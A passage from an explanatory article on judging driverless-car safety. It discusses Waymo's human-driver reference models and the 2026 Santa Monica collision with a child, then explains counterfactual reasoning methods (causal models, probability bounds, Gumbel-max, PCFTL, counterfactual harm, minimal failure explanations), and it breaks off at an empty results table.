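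Scanlon and colleagues compared NIEON with the Waymo Driver in the 16 conflicts that remained after they removed three rear-end collisions and 20 crashes that the Waymo Driver avoided without an emergency manoeuvre from the 39 responder roles. The Waymo Driver avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The Waymo Driver reduced total serious-injury risk by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. In each of the six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid, the Waymo Driver had the lower injury risk, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of those six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

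The difference of two crashes out of 16 is small, and the comparison covers only the last moments. NIEON takes over at the speed and position the Waymo Driver had chosen, so both benefit from any earlier caution by the Waymo Driver. Including the 20 crashes avoided through that caution, the Waymo Driver avoided 32 of the 39 crashes and NIEON avoided 30. An attentive human who approached the conflict as the Waymo Driver did could therefore achieve most of the improvement over the original drivers. The comparison does not show whether a careful human would have approached it that way.

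Starting at the Waymo Driver's speed can also put NIEON at a disadvantage. In one of the 16 conflicts, the driver in the real crash was travelling just below the speed limit, while the Waymo Driver approached at the limit. NIEON therefore started at the limit too, did not slow down in time, and had a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver.

### A reference driver that changes its plan

In 2026, Waymo introduced a more detailed model called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Unlike NIEON, which responds once with a set manoeuvre, ReD chooses which manoeuvre to make and can change it as the situation develops. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind ReD. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology.

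The model uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to observe what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to stay in lane, keep moving at a comfortable speed, and avoid collisions and harsh braking or steering. The simulated driver gives each possible plan a score called expected free energy, where lower is better. A plan scores lower the closer its likely results come to these preferences and the more useful information it would gather.

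Perception comes first. People don't directly see how fast another car is approaching. They see its image grow, an effect called looming. If a car is w metres wide and d metres ahead, and the gap is closing at v metres per second, the image grows at approximately

looming = w × v / d²

in radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide, 30 metres ahead and closing at 2 m/s, that is 0.004. At 60 metres, the gap would have to close at 8 m/s to produce the same looming. The simulated driver cannot detect looming below a certain threshold, so it is slower to notice that a distant car has started to brake.

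The simulated driver then generates many possible movements for the other vehicle. At first it gives more weight to those that follow the rules of the road, just as most people assume that an oncoming car will stay on its own side. If the other vehicle breaks a rule, the simulated driver stops giving lawful movements this extra weight.

At each step, the simulated driver measures how badly its current plan is likely to turn out, which the theory treats as surprise, and adds this to a running total. It makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, so it responds faster to more urgent dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 10. A mild threat that adds 1 every tenth of a second triggers a new plan after a second, while a serious one that adds 5 triggers it after a fifth of a second.

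The simulated driver chooses a new plan by comparing a limited number of options and picking the best. The number is limited because people under pressure do not consider every option. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds. If the plan turns out badly, surprise builds up again and the driver chooses another.

In an example from Schumann and colleagues, the simulated driver is following another car at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front brakes. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so it starts to slow down 1.4 seconds after the car in front.

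### How well ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of conflict. For a car braking ahead, they used published results on how quickly people brake and real-world data on how hard they brake. For an oncoming car that cuts across the road, they used a driving-simulator experiment in Leeds. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit these two conflicts, then kept the same settings for the third, in which a car turns right at an intersection without giving way. The human data for the third conflict came from 52 people in a driving simulator in Guelph, Canada.

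The third test is the most informative, because the researchers could not tune the model to fit it. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers'. Like the human drivers, it avoided most collisions when the turning car had first stopped and often crashed when the car had kept moving. It crashed slightly less often than they did when the car had kept moving. About a tenth of the human drivers in that situation crashed without any visible reaction, possibly because they were distracted, and the model does not simulate distraction.

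In the Leeds experiment, the model usually escaped in the same direction as people. But when the oncoming car came only partly into the driver's lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less, which is unsurprising because one simulated driver represented many different people.

Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, it reacted much too quickly and avoided all the intersection collisions, including those that people could not avoid. Without looming, it braked too early for cars far ahead. Removing the bonus for gathering information made almost no difference in these conflicts. The other parts seem necessary to reproduce what people do, at least in situations like these.

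A model that reproduces human behaviour also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car in the Leeds experiment headed straight for them, most people hit it, and so did the model in about 82% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues increased the number of plans it evaluated tenfold, its collision rate fell to about 52%. Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". A driverless car could match that benchmark in this conflict while crashing about four times out of five. That may be a fair standard if nobody could reasonably do better, but the lower collision rate suggests that a driver with more capacity to plan could.

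### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says she had got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

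Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. Waymo said this difference demonstrates the car's safety benefit, but did not show the calculation.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this comparison starts too late. Koopman notes that children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time would expect that a child might run out, and would slow down before one did. A model like NIEON leaves this out because it covers only the response once the child is visible.

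Some arithmetic shows how much the approach speed matters. A car that brakes with constant deceleration a over a distance d slows down according to

(speed at contact)² = (speed on approach)² − 2ad

The Waymo car slowed from 17 to about 6 mph, so 2ad was 17² − 6² = 253, where a is its deceleration and d its braking distance. A car approaching at √253 mph (about 15.9 mph) or slower would have stopped within the same distance by braking equally hard. At 15 mph, just 2 mph slower than the Waymo, it would have needed only 225/253, or 89%, of that distance to stop and would not have hit her.

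The 15.9 mph figure assumes constant deceleration, the same braking point and the same path for the girl, none of which is exactly right. A slower car would probably have started braking at an earlier point on the road, because it covers less ground while its software reacts. It would also have reached the spot later, when the girl might have been further across the road or not there at all.

According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph, the car was well under the limit. A car at that speed covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. On the assumptions above, if the slower zone had extended just past the place where the girl crossed, a car that obeyed its limit would have stopped in time.

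This does not yet show that a careful human would have done better than the Waymo car, because a human also takes longer to react. The modelled human slowed from 17 to 14 mph, which gives 2ad = 289 − 196 = 93. The table shows what happens if the same person approaches more slowly. In the third column, the person starts braking at the same point. In the fourth, the child instead appears at the same distance from the car, the person takes one second to respond, and the car then brakes at 8.3 m/s².

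| Approach speed | Waymo Driver, same braking point | Modelled human, same braking point | Modelled human, one-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | hits at 11.5 mph | hits at 7.6 mph |
| 13 mph | stops | hits at 8.7 mph | stops |

A human driver would have to approach at about 11 mph under the first set of assumptions, or just under 15 mph under the second, to hit the girl no harder than the Waymo car did. Whether Koopman's careful driver would have done better therefore depends on how slowly that driver would have passed the queue. Researchers could measure this by recording the speeds of ordinary drivers on the same street at drop-off time. Until someone does, Waymo's comparison supports the claim that its car reacted quickly, but doesn't show that a careful human would have hurt the girl more.

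ReD may eventually help here. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. But all three published tests involve a visible vehicle, and other vehicles in the model do not react to the simulated driver. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs to represent how people perceive something crossing in front of them, such as a pedestrian, and to better account for several people hidden behind obstacles. Both improvements would matter for a child stepping out from behind an SUV.

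The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it released its account on 3 March 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened its own evaluation on 28 January. It is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children nearby, which is close to Koopman's question. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but that query concerns school buses, not this collision.

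### What the replays miss

Human crash records contain no crashes that only a machine would cause, just as Wald's sample of returning planes contained none that had been shot down. Suppose a city has 100 fatal crashes in a decade, and replays show that driverless cars would prevent 80 of them. The total falls to 30 if the cars also cause 10 fatal crashes of a new kind, but rises to 110 if they cause 90, and the replays give the same result in both cases. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, a harm that few people would have looked for in records of human driving.

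Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that Waymo looks for such failures in other ways, including hazard analysis, billions of miles of simulated driving and a gradual introduction with trained operators. They also note that people may misunderstand what a driverless car is about to do, or behave differently around one, which could lead to new kinds of crash even if the software drives as intended.

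The simulator can also model the software inaccurately. In the Chandler study, the simulated sensors performed as well as real ones on average, but real sensors sometimes do worse. Scanlon and colleagues say that some of the intersection crashes were avoided by small margins. A car at 40 mph travels 1.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so if it missed another vehicle by a metre, slightly slower detection could have led to a collision. The NIEON comparison was more cautious about delays, because it assumed that every part of the software ran at its 95th-percentile time, which is longer than it would take 95% of the time.

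The five runs of each case always agreed on whether there was a collision, but they could not reveal errors in the reconstruction because they all started from the same estimate of how the crash had happened. If the police report led the engineers to set the other car's speed 10 mph too low, all five runs repeated the mistake. A better approach, which Scanlon and colleagues mention as future work, is to vary the uncertain speeds and positions and report how often the vehicles collide.

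Finally, Waymo's own employees ran the Chandler and NIEON studies. As a precaution, the company tried to include every fatal crash in the city over ten years, so it could not choose only the crashes its software handled well. The firm that reconstructed the crashes also did not know who would use the results. Still, Waymo considers every crash it learns about for its library of test scenarios, so later versions of the software may have been developed with these crashes in mind. Doing well on them again would be weaker evidence.

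Waymo has released research code for its active inference model under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can test how well the model matches human drivers. But they can't check the 14 mph figure for Santa Monica without the car's record of when the child became visible and the settings Waymo used for its modelled human.

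## Computing counterfactuals from a causal model

A crash replay keeps some things as they were, such as the other car's path, and changes others. A structural causal model specifies which things stay the same and which change. It is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved noise. The noise represents everything that affects the outcome but is missing from the model.

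Suppose a drone flies towards a fence 10 metres away. Each second its controller commands a movement, and the wind adds or subtracts a little:

new position = old position + commanded movement + wind

The controller commanded moves of 4, 4 and 2 metres. The drone's logged positions were 4.5, 8 and 10.5 metres, so it crossed the fence. Would a gentler controller, commanding moves of 4, 3 and 2 metres, have kept it inside?

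Computing the answer takes three steps. The first, abduction, is to work out the noise from the log. The drone moved 4.5 metres on a command of 4, so the wind added 0.5 metres. The same calculation shows that the wind then took away 0.5 and then added 0.5. The second step, action, is to replace the old commands with the new ones without changing the rest of the model. The third, prediction, is to run the equations again with the same wind. This puts the drone at 4.5, 7 and 9.5 metres, so it would have stopped half a metre short of the fence.

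A forecast of the gentler controller's future flights would use new gusts instead. If each gust is equally likely to push the drone 0.5 metres forwards or backwards, the gentler controller crosses the fence on one flight in eight, when all three gusts push forwards. The counterfactual concerns only the logged flight, where the gusts did not all push forwards, and it assumes that the same gusts would have hit a drone a metre further back.

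### Why data alone do not settle the answer

Subtraction recovered the wind exactly, but the noise can rarely be recovered exactly when chance picks one outcome from a list, as it does in many models of autonomous systems. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. An engineer may want to replay a logged run under another policy, but many different values of the noise could have produced the same log.

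In a single-step example, cars in a certain kind of conflict crash 50% of the time if they do not brake and 40% of the time if they do. For a car that did not brake and crashed, the probability that braking would have prevented the crash is what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity.

Imagine 100 such conflicts, 50 of which end in a crash without braking and 40 with it. Braking can fail to save at most 40 of the 50, so it saves at least 10, and the probability is at least

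(0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2

At the other extreme, the 40 conflicts that crash with braking could all be among the 50 that are harmless without it. Braking would then save all 50 of the original crashes and cause 40 new ones. In general the upper bound is the smaller of P(crash without braking) and P(no crash with braking), divided by P(crash without braking):

min(0.5, 0.6) / 0.5 = 1

The probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, for the same reason that the missed cyclist's chance of being seen in medium light ranged from 12.5% to 100%. Tian and Pearl proved that such bounds cannot be narrowed without further information or assumptions.

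The answer is exactly 0.2 if we assume monotonicity, which here means that braking never causes a crash that would not otherwise have happened. This assumption can fail, because braking on ice can cause a skid and braking hard in traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

Other kinds of data can narrow the range too. Suppose the 50% and 40% come from a simulator experiment that decided at random which drivers braked. On the road, of every 100 drivers from the same population, 50 brake and 15 of those crash, while 50 do not brake and 35 of those crash. According to the experiment, 40 would crash if everyone braked. Fifteen of these are the drivers who braked and crashed, so the other 25 are among the 50 who did not brake. Only 15 of those 50 escaped a crash, so between 10 and 25 of the 35 who crashed would still have crashed if they had braked. Braking would therefore have saved between 10 and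 25 of the 35, which narrows the range to between 0.29 and 0.71.

Knowing the road surface may also help. Suppose 80 of the original 100 conflicts happen on dry roads, where braking cuts crashes from 40 to 24, and 20 happen on ice, where it raises them from 10 to 16. The totals are still 50 and 40, but braking must prevent at least 16 crashes on dry roads, so the lower bound rises from 0.2 to 0.32. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites a result by Dawid and Musio that such a split improves the lower bound only if the action helps in some groups and hurts in others. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of what causes what to tighten the bounds.

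The lower bound exceeds 0.5 when the risk without braking is more than double the risk with braking. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as their test for legal responsibility. They call this test a conservative reading of "more probable than not", provided nothing else explains the difference in risk.

### The Gumbel-max model

Engineers who want a single answer have to choose a model of the noise. The most popular choice for Markov decision processes is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019).

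The model gives each possible next state a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. Each random number is computed as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this distribution, each state occurs with exactly the probability the model gives it.

For the braking example, the computer repeatedly draws a random number for "crash" and another for "no crash", adds log 0.5 to each, and keeps the pair only if "crash" has the higher total, because a crash occurred. It then takes the original random numbers in each kept pair and adds the logs of the probabilities for braking, log 0.4 for "crash" and log 0.6 for "no crash". "Crash" still has the higher total in 80% of the kept pairs, so under the model, the probability that braking would have prevented the crash is 0.2. To replay a whole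 run, the computer repeats this procedure for every step of the log.

The main reason to prefer this model to the many others that fit the same probabilities is a property called counterfactual stability. This means that the replay keeps the observed outcome unless the change makes some alternative more likely relative to that outcome. The property seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about the world. In the braking example, it gives the same answer as assuming that braking never causes a crash.

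### A language for what-if requirements

Safety requirements usually concern many steps, and engineers write them in temporal logics, which are formal languages for statements such as "the drone stays clear of obstacles for the next 20 steps". Standard temporal logics describe a system with one fixed policy. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a logic called PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic) that can also describe a change of policy. Its central operator is

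I@t.P≥p(φ)

Here I is the change, usually a switch to another policy, t is the number of steps before the end of the log at which the switch happens, and φ is the requirement. The formula is true if, from the switch onward, φ would hold with probability at least p. The statement is interventional when t = 0, since the switch happens now and the statement is a forecast of what the new policy will do, and counterfactual when t is larger. A related operator, Δ, gives the difference one policy makes compared with another.

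Kazemi and Paoletti suggest a formula they call a regret monitor. With some numbers filled in, it reads

∅@10.P<0.99(G[0,20] clear) → I@10.P≥0.99(G[0,20] clear)

The symbol ∅ means no change, and G[0,20] means "at every step from 0 to 20". The formula means that if the drone's present policy, starting from ten steps ago, has less than a 99% chance of staying clear of obstacles for twenty steps, then the new policy would have had at least a 99% chance had it taken over at that point.

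The log covers only the first ten of the twenty steps. PCFTL infers the noise for those ten from the log and draws new noise for the rest, which have not been observed. The later steps matter if neither policy causes a collision in the first ten but one leaves the drone heading for a wall.

A computer checks a formula by sampling replays until the evidence is strong enough. Suppose it has to decide whether a probability is at least 90%. It compares two hypotheses, 88% and 92%, by tracking the likelihood of the results under the first divided by their likelihood under the second. Each replay that meets the requirement multiplies this ratio by 0.88/0.92, and each failure multiplies it by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. If engineers accept a 5% risk of a wrong "no" and a 20% risk of a wrong "yes", the computer answers "no" when the ratio reaches 16 and "yes" when it falls to 0.21. Seven failures in a row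 are enough for a "no", and 36 successes in a row are enough for a "yes".

Kazemi and Paoletti tested PCFTL on a four-by-four grid where a simulated agent had ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area, with a 10% chance of a random slip at each move. They logged runs under a deliberately poor policy and replayed them under the best one. The replays succeeded clearly more often than the original runs, and those that switched to the best policy one step later succeeded somewhat less often. They also tested neural networks on four larger grid tasks, such as finding a key and opening a door. Networks trained for 10 million steps met the 90% requirement, while those trained for only 200 steps failed it, and no check needed more than 125 sampled runs.

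The experiments show that a barely trained network does worse, which could be learned without a logic. They also show that the checking is quick, at least in small simulated worlds whose probabilities the researchers knew. The counterfactual answers depend on the Gumbel-max assumption, so the experiments don't establish that those answers are right.

### Bounds over every compatible model

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability across all causal models that fit the known probabilities and the log, rather than choosing one model.

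Earlier methods did this by optimisation, which quickly becomes unmanageable. In a complete model, each possible value of the noise specifies a next state for every combination of state and action. A grid of 16 squares with four possible moves has 64 combinations, so the noise can take 16^64 values, or about 10^77. Lally and colleagues proved that the optimisation always reduces to short formulas. Let q be the ordinary probability of what happened and p the ordinary probability of the replayed transition. Without further assumptions,

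lowest = max(0, (p − (1 − q)) / q)

highest = min(1, p / q)

In the braking example, q is 0.5 and p, the chance of a crash with braking, is 0.4. The replayed car crashes with a probability between 0 and 0.8, so braking prevents the crash with a probability between 0.2 and 1, as before.

These formulas also show that a log constrains counterfactual probabilities least when the observed event was rare. If the observed event had a 1% chance, then any replayed transition with an ordinary probability between 1% and 99% could have any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1. Accidents, which investigators most want to replay, are usually rare events.

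To narrow the ranges, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. The second says that an observed outcome cannot become less likely in the replay, and that a possible outcome that did not happen cannot become more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate counterfactual monotonicity. In their example, a system in state 0 could have moved to state 2 but moved to state 1 instead. The ordinary chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 60%, but Gumbel-max raises it to 65% in the replay.

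In the braking crash, the new assumption means a replayed car that brakes must still crash at least 40% of the time. The probability that braking prevents the crash can therefore be at most 0.6, down from 1. Gumbel-max's answer, 0.2, is the lowest value in the remaining range.

Lally and colleagues then choose the policy that does best in the worst compatible model. The table compares this policy with the one Gumbel-max recommends, with results averaged over 100 randomly logged runs in each of five simulated environments. Rewards are on a different scale in each environment.

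| Environment | Average width of range, no assumptions | Average width of range, both assumptions | Worst-case reward, robust policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, highly random | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake (navigation) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 2.6 |
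| Aircraft control | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was bound to win this comparison, because by definition it does best in the worst case. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows that in the sepsis simulation a policy that looks good under Gumbel-max can do very badly if another compatible model is the true one.

The ranges are less precise, and the policy based on them is somewhat more cautious. In the highly random grid, the average range covers more than half of the scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty builds up over several steps. The robust policy there keeps to the logged actions unless a change is guaranteed to improve on them. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes gets a higher reward and sometimes a far lower one. In one sepsis run that had ended catastrophically, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, but neither policy reliably improved on what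 had happened.

Building the replay model with the formulas was also 4 to 251 times faster than with Gumbel-max, which has to sample. But both methods need the true transition probabilities, and estimating them from data adds an error that the bounds do not yet include.

Lally and colleagues also checked their method against the new policy's true average reward in the random grid. When they averaged their bounds over up to 100 logged runs, the true value fell between them. The Gumbel-max average was close to the true value too. These results support the calculations, but they can't show which model is right about a particular run. Averaging counterfactuals over enough runs gives an ordinary forecast of the new policy's reward, which is the same for every compatible model.

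### When the log stops mattering

A long replay can drift so far from the logged run that the log no longer affects it. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens under Gumbel-max. The log gives information only about next states that the real system could have reached at that moment. If the replayed system could reach none of those states, the log does not affect the random numbers that decide its next move, so the replay is now a forecast, even though it still looks like a counterfactual.

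For example, suppose a delivery robot turned left and got stuck, and engineers replay the run with a right turn. Once the robot is in the other street, a Gumbel-max replay draws new random values at every step. The replay therefore shows how a typical day in that street goes, though the engineers may believe it shows how that particular day would have gone. Other compatible models could link the two streets, for instance through weather, so the original run stops influencing the replay partly because of the choice of Gumbel-max.

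Kazemi and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the replay be able to return, within a chosen number of steps k, to a point where the log influences it. Increasing k allows better outcomes, but they have less to do with what happened in the log.

In one test, an agent on a grid fell into a dangerous square at step 3 of an 11-step run. When k was 6 or less, no replay did better, because every permitted path led back to the dangerous square. When k was 7, the agent could reach the goal. In a simulated epidemic that began with one infected person and nine susceptible ones, the logged policy did nothing. Replays that remained influenced by the log reduced infections. With no restriction, the replayed policy vaccinated the infected person at once and ended the epidemic, but the replay no longer described the logged outbreak.

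The difficulty was clearest in simulated sepsis patients. When a run ended badly but not catastrophically, k = 3 was enough to find the best possible replay. In catastrophic runs, the first few treatments had mattered most, and changing them took the replay far from the log. Counterfactuals may therefore be least informative about catastrophic failures, which are the ones engineers most want to understand.

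### Small errors that grow

Even a model with the right equations can give a wrong replay if the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow rapidly. An error of 1 millimetre that doubles every second grows to about a metre after 10 seconds and a kilometre after 20.

Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* on two standard chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler systems, and on a non-chaotic model of population growth. They simulated noisy measurements, inferred the noise from them, and asked what would have happened from a slightly different starting point. For the chaotic systems, they shifted the starting point by one ten-thousandth of a unit.

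The replays of the Lorenz system departed from the reference path at around step 500 with the true parameters, around step 300 with parameters estimated from the measurements, and around step 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range that the data allowed. The same estimates fitted the observed run well throughout. The population model's replays stayed close to the reference path when its parameters were known or slightly wrong.

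The step-500 figure needs some caution because Aalaila and colleagues calculated the reference path without random disturbances, whereas the replays included the disturbances inferred from the data. In a chaotic system, that difference alone would eventually separate the two paths. The comparison between known and uncertain parameters is more persuasive evidence that a simulator can reproduce the log and still be wrong about the alternative. Errors have much less time to grow in a replay of the last few seconds before a crash than in a replay of an hour of city traffic.

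### Counterfactual harm

Counterfactuals also offer a way to define harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) opens with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, because half of the 40% whom treatment 1 does not help recover anyway. Yet doctors prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

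Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparison with a default action, such as no treatment. They score each outcome the person might have had under the default by how much better it is than the actual outcome, giving zero if it is no better. Harm is the average of these scores, weighted by how probable each default outcome is given what happened. They define benefit the same way, except that the scores measure how much worse each default outcome is than the actual one.

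If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have survived untreated, and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so their average results are the same. An agent that subtracts an extra penalty for harm will choose treatment 1.

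They then prove a theorem about distribution shift. An objective is factual if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, as nearly all objectives in machine learning do. If the person's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on the agent's action, then for every factual objective there is some shift in conditions under which optimizing it leads the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. Retraining the agent under the new conditions does not fix this.

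For example, suppose a developer adds a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, and the agent correctly picks treatment 1. If the two treatments then swap mechanisms, treatment 1 becomes the one that kills, but both still leave 80% alive. The agent's data look the same as before, so it still picks treatment 1.

The theorem establishes that such a shift exists, but not that it is likely. The harm-averse agent avoids this outcome only if it has the correct causal model after the shift. It could not get that model from the survival rates alone, because under either treatment they are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients dying who would have lived untreated.

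Richens and colleagues applied the definition of harm to a dose-response model fitted to trial data for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A dose somewhat lower than the one with the greatest average improvement reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. The definition can also apply to an AI system's own expectations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a system's behaviour to derive bounds on how much harm its internal model predicts from a decision.

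Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that the idea can produce circular rankings when there are more than two options. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. This can happen, to use invented scores where higher is better, if three equally common kinds of patient score 1, 2 and 3 under A, 2, 3 and 1 under B, and 3, 1 and 2 under C. Moving from A to B makes one kind worse off, while moving back makes two worse off. The same holds from B to C and from C to A, so each treatment looks less harmful than the one before it.

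This circle arises from counting how many patients lose. If harm also depends on how much they lose, as in the definition by Richens and colleagues, A and B rank equally, because either one kind of patient loses 2 points or two kinds lose 1 point each. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm by expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. But that ranking treats the two treatments in the original example as equally good, and the counterfactual definition was meant to explain why they are not.

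Another objection is that the simple comparison misses harm that would have happened anyway. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian whom the next car would have hit a second later, then by that comparison the robotaxi did no harm, which few people would accept. Richens and colleagues answer that a more detailed analysis of the causal path from action to outcome can handle such cases. They reject a rival definition of harm partly because it is too hard to compute for all but simple models.

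The choice of default may be the most practical difficulty for driverless cars. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child at about 6 mph. The car did no harm compared with Waymo's modelled human, who would have hit her at 14 mph, but it did harm compared with a driver who had slowed to 13 mph before she appeared and might have stopped in time.

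## Finding the smallest change that prevents a failure

Engineers replaying a logged run must first choose what to change, such as the driver or the policy, but after a failed test they often don't know which change to try. Suppose a simulated car has crashed on a track with 19 obstacles, and its controller is a neural network that nobody can interpret. A computer can search for a similar case in which the car gets through, and the difference between the two cases is a possible diagnosis.

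Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul's *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) describes DeCaF, a tool that looks for the smallest change to a failed test's inputs that would make it pass. In one example, a simulated automatic transmission has to keep the engine below 4,750 rpm. Each test sets seven throttle values and three brake values over 50 seconds. DeCaF runs many simulations and trains a simple model to predict which inputs will pass. It uses the model to look for passing inputs close to the failed one, then runs each candidate in the simulator to check. For one failed test, it changed two throttle values and one brake value.

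The engine had broken the limit within the first ten seconds, but two of the three changes came later. If there was no later violation, those two changes were unnecessary, because a driver's input at 35 seconds can't affect the engine at ten seconds. Ghazal and colleagues checked for unnecessary changes by undoing the changes to one input at a time and running the test again. On average across three simulated systems, DeCaF's most successful version found a working change for 82% of failed tests, but the changes proved necessary in only 55% of those cases.

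### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between causes that reproduce a failure and causes whose removal prevents it. In the paper's example, a car with a neural controller hits obstacle 6 on a crowded track.

A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that produces the same crash when engineers remove all other obstacles from the track. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the original track changes the outcome. Each set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

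Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation of this crash. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so they are a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash on their own. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) likewise notes that several minimal sets can each be sufficient for the same failure.

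Removing an obstacle could cause a crash, because the controller may be steering clear of danger in response to that obstacle. Engineers therefore have to simulate each removal. If removing an obstacle could only make the track easier, they could instead derive the necessary explanations from a full list of the sufficient ones, by choosing at least one obstacle from each.

"Necessary" is also weaker here than in ordinary speech. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 isn't strictly required, because removing obstacle 6, the one the car hit, would prevent this crash too. The definition requires only that the original failure does not recur, so the outcome counts as changed even if the car misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 9 instead.

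### Searching for the obstacles that matter

Nineteen obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets, too many to simulate. Yaacov and colleagues start by removing random groups of obstacles, 50 times in their main experiments, and keeping the groups whose removal changes the outcome. They then discard any group that contains a smaller one they kept. Each obstacle gets a score of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to. For example, if the remaining groups are obstacles 1 and 3 and obstacles 2, 4 and 7, then obstacles 1 and 3 score 1/2 and the other three score 1/3.

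The program then removes obstacles in order of score until the outcome changes, and checks whether removing only some of them would have been enough. The scores affect only the speed of the search, so even with bad scores the program will find a necessary explanation, provided that removing all the removable obstacles prevents the crash. Yaacov and colleagues did not let the program remove the obstacle the car hit, because that would have been a trivial answer.

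They compared this with trying every subset in order of size. The scores reduced the number of simulations on every track, but how much varied widely. The number fell from 264 to 60 on a long, wide track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on a curved road with 19 obstacles in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator.

Engineers can also use a necessary explanation to build a similar scene without the crash, by moving only the obstacles in that explanation. Yaacov and colleagues used a third of their simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to move those obstacles at random. They compared this method with DeCaF and with random changes to the whole scene. The table shows the results for MetaDrive roads with 19 obstacles, where each method tried to prevent 20 crashes per road. Distance is how far the new scene is from the original, measured only for crashes that all three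 methods avoided.

| Road | Measure | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
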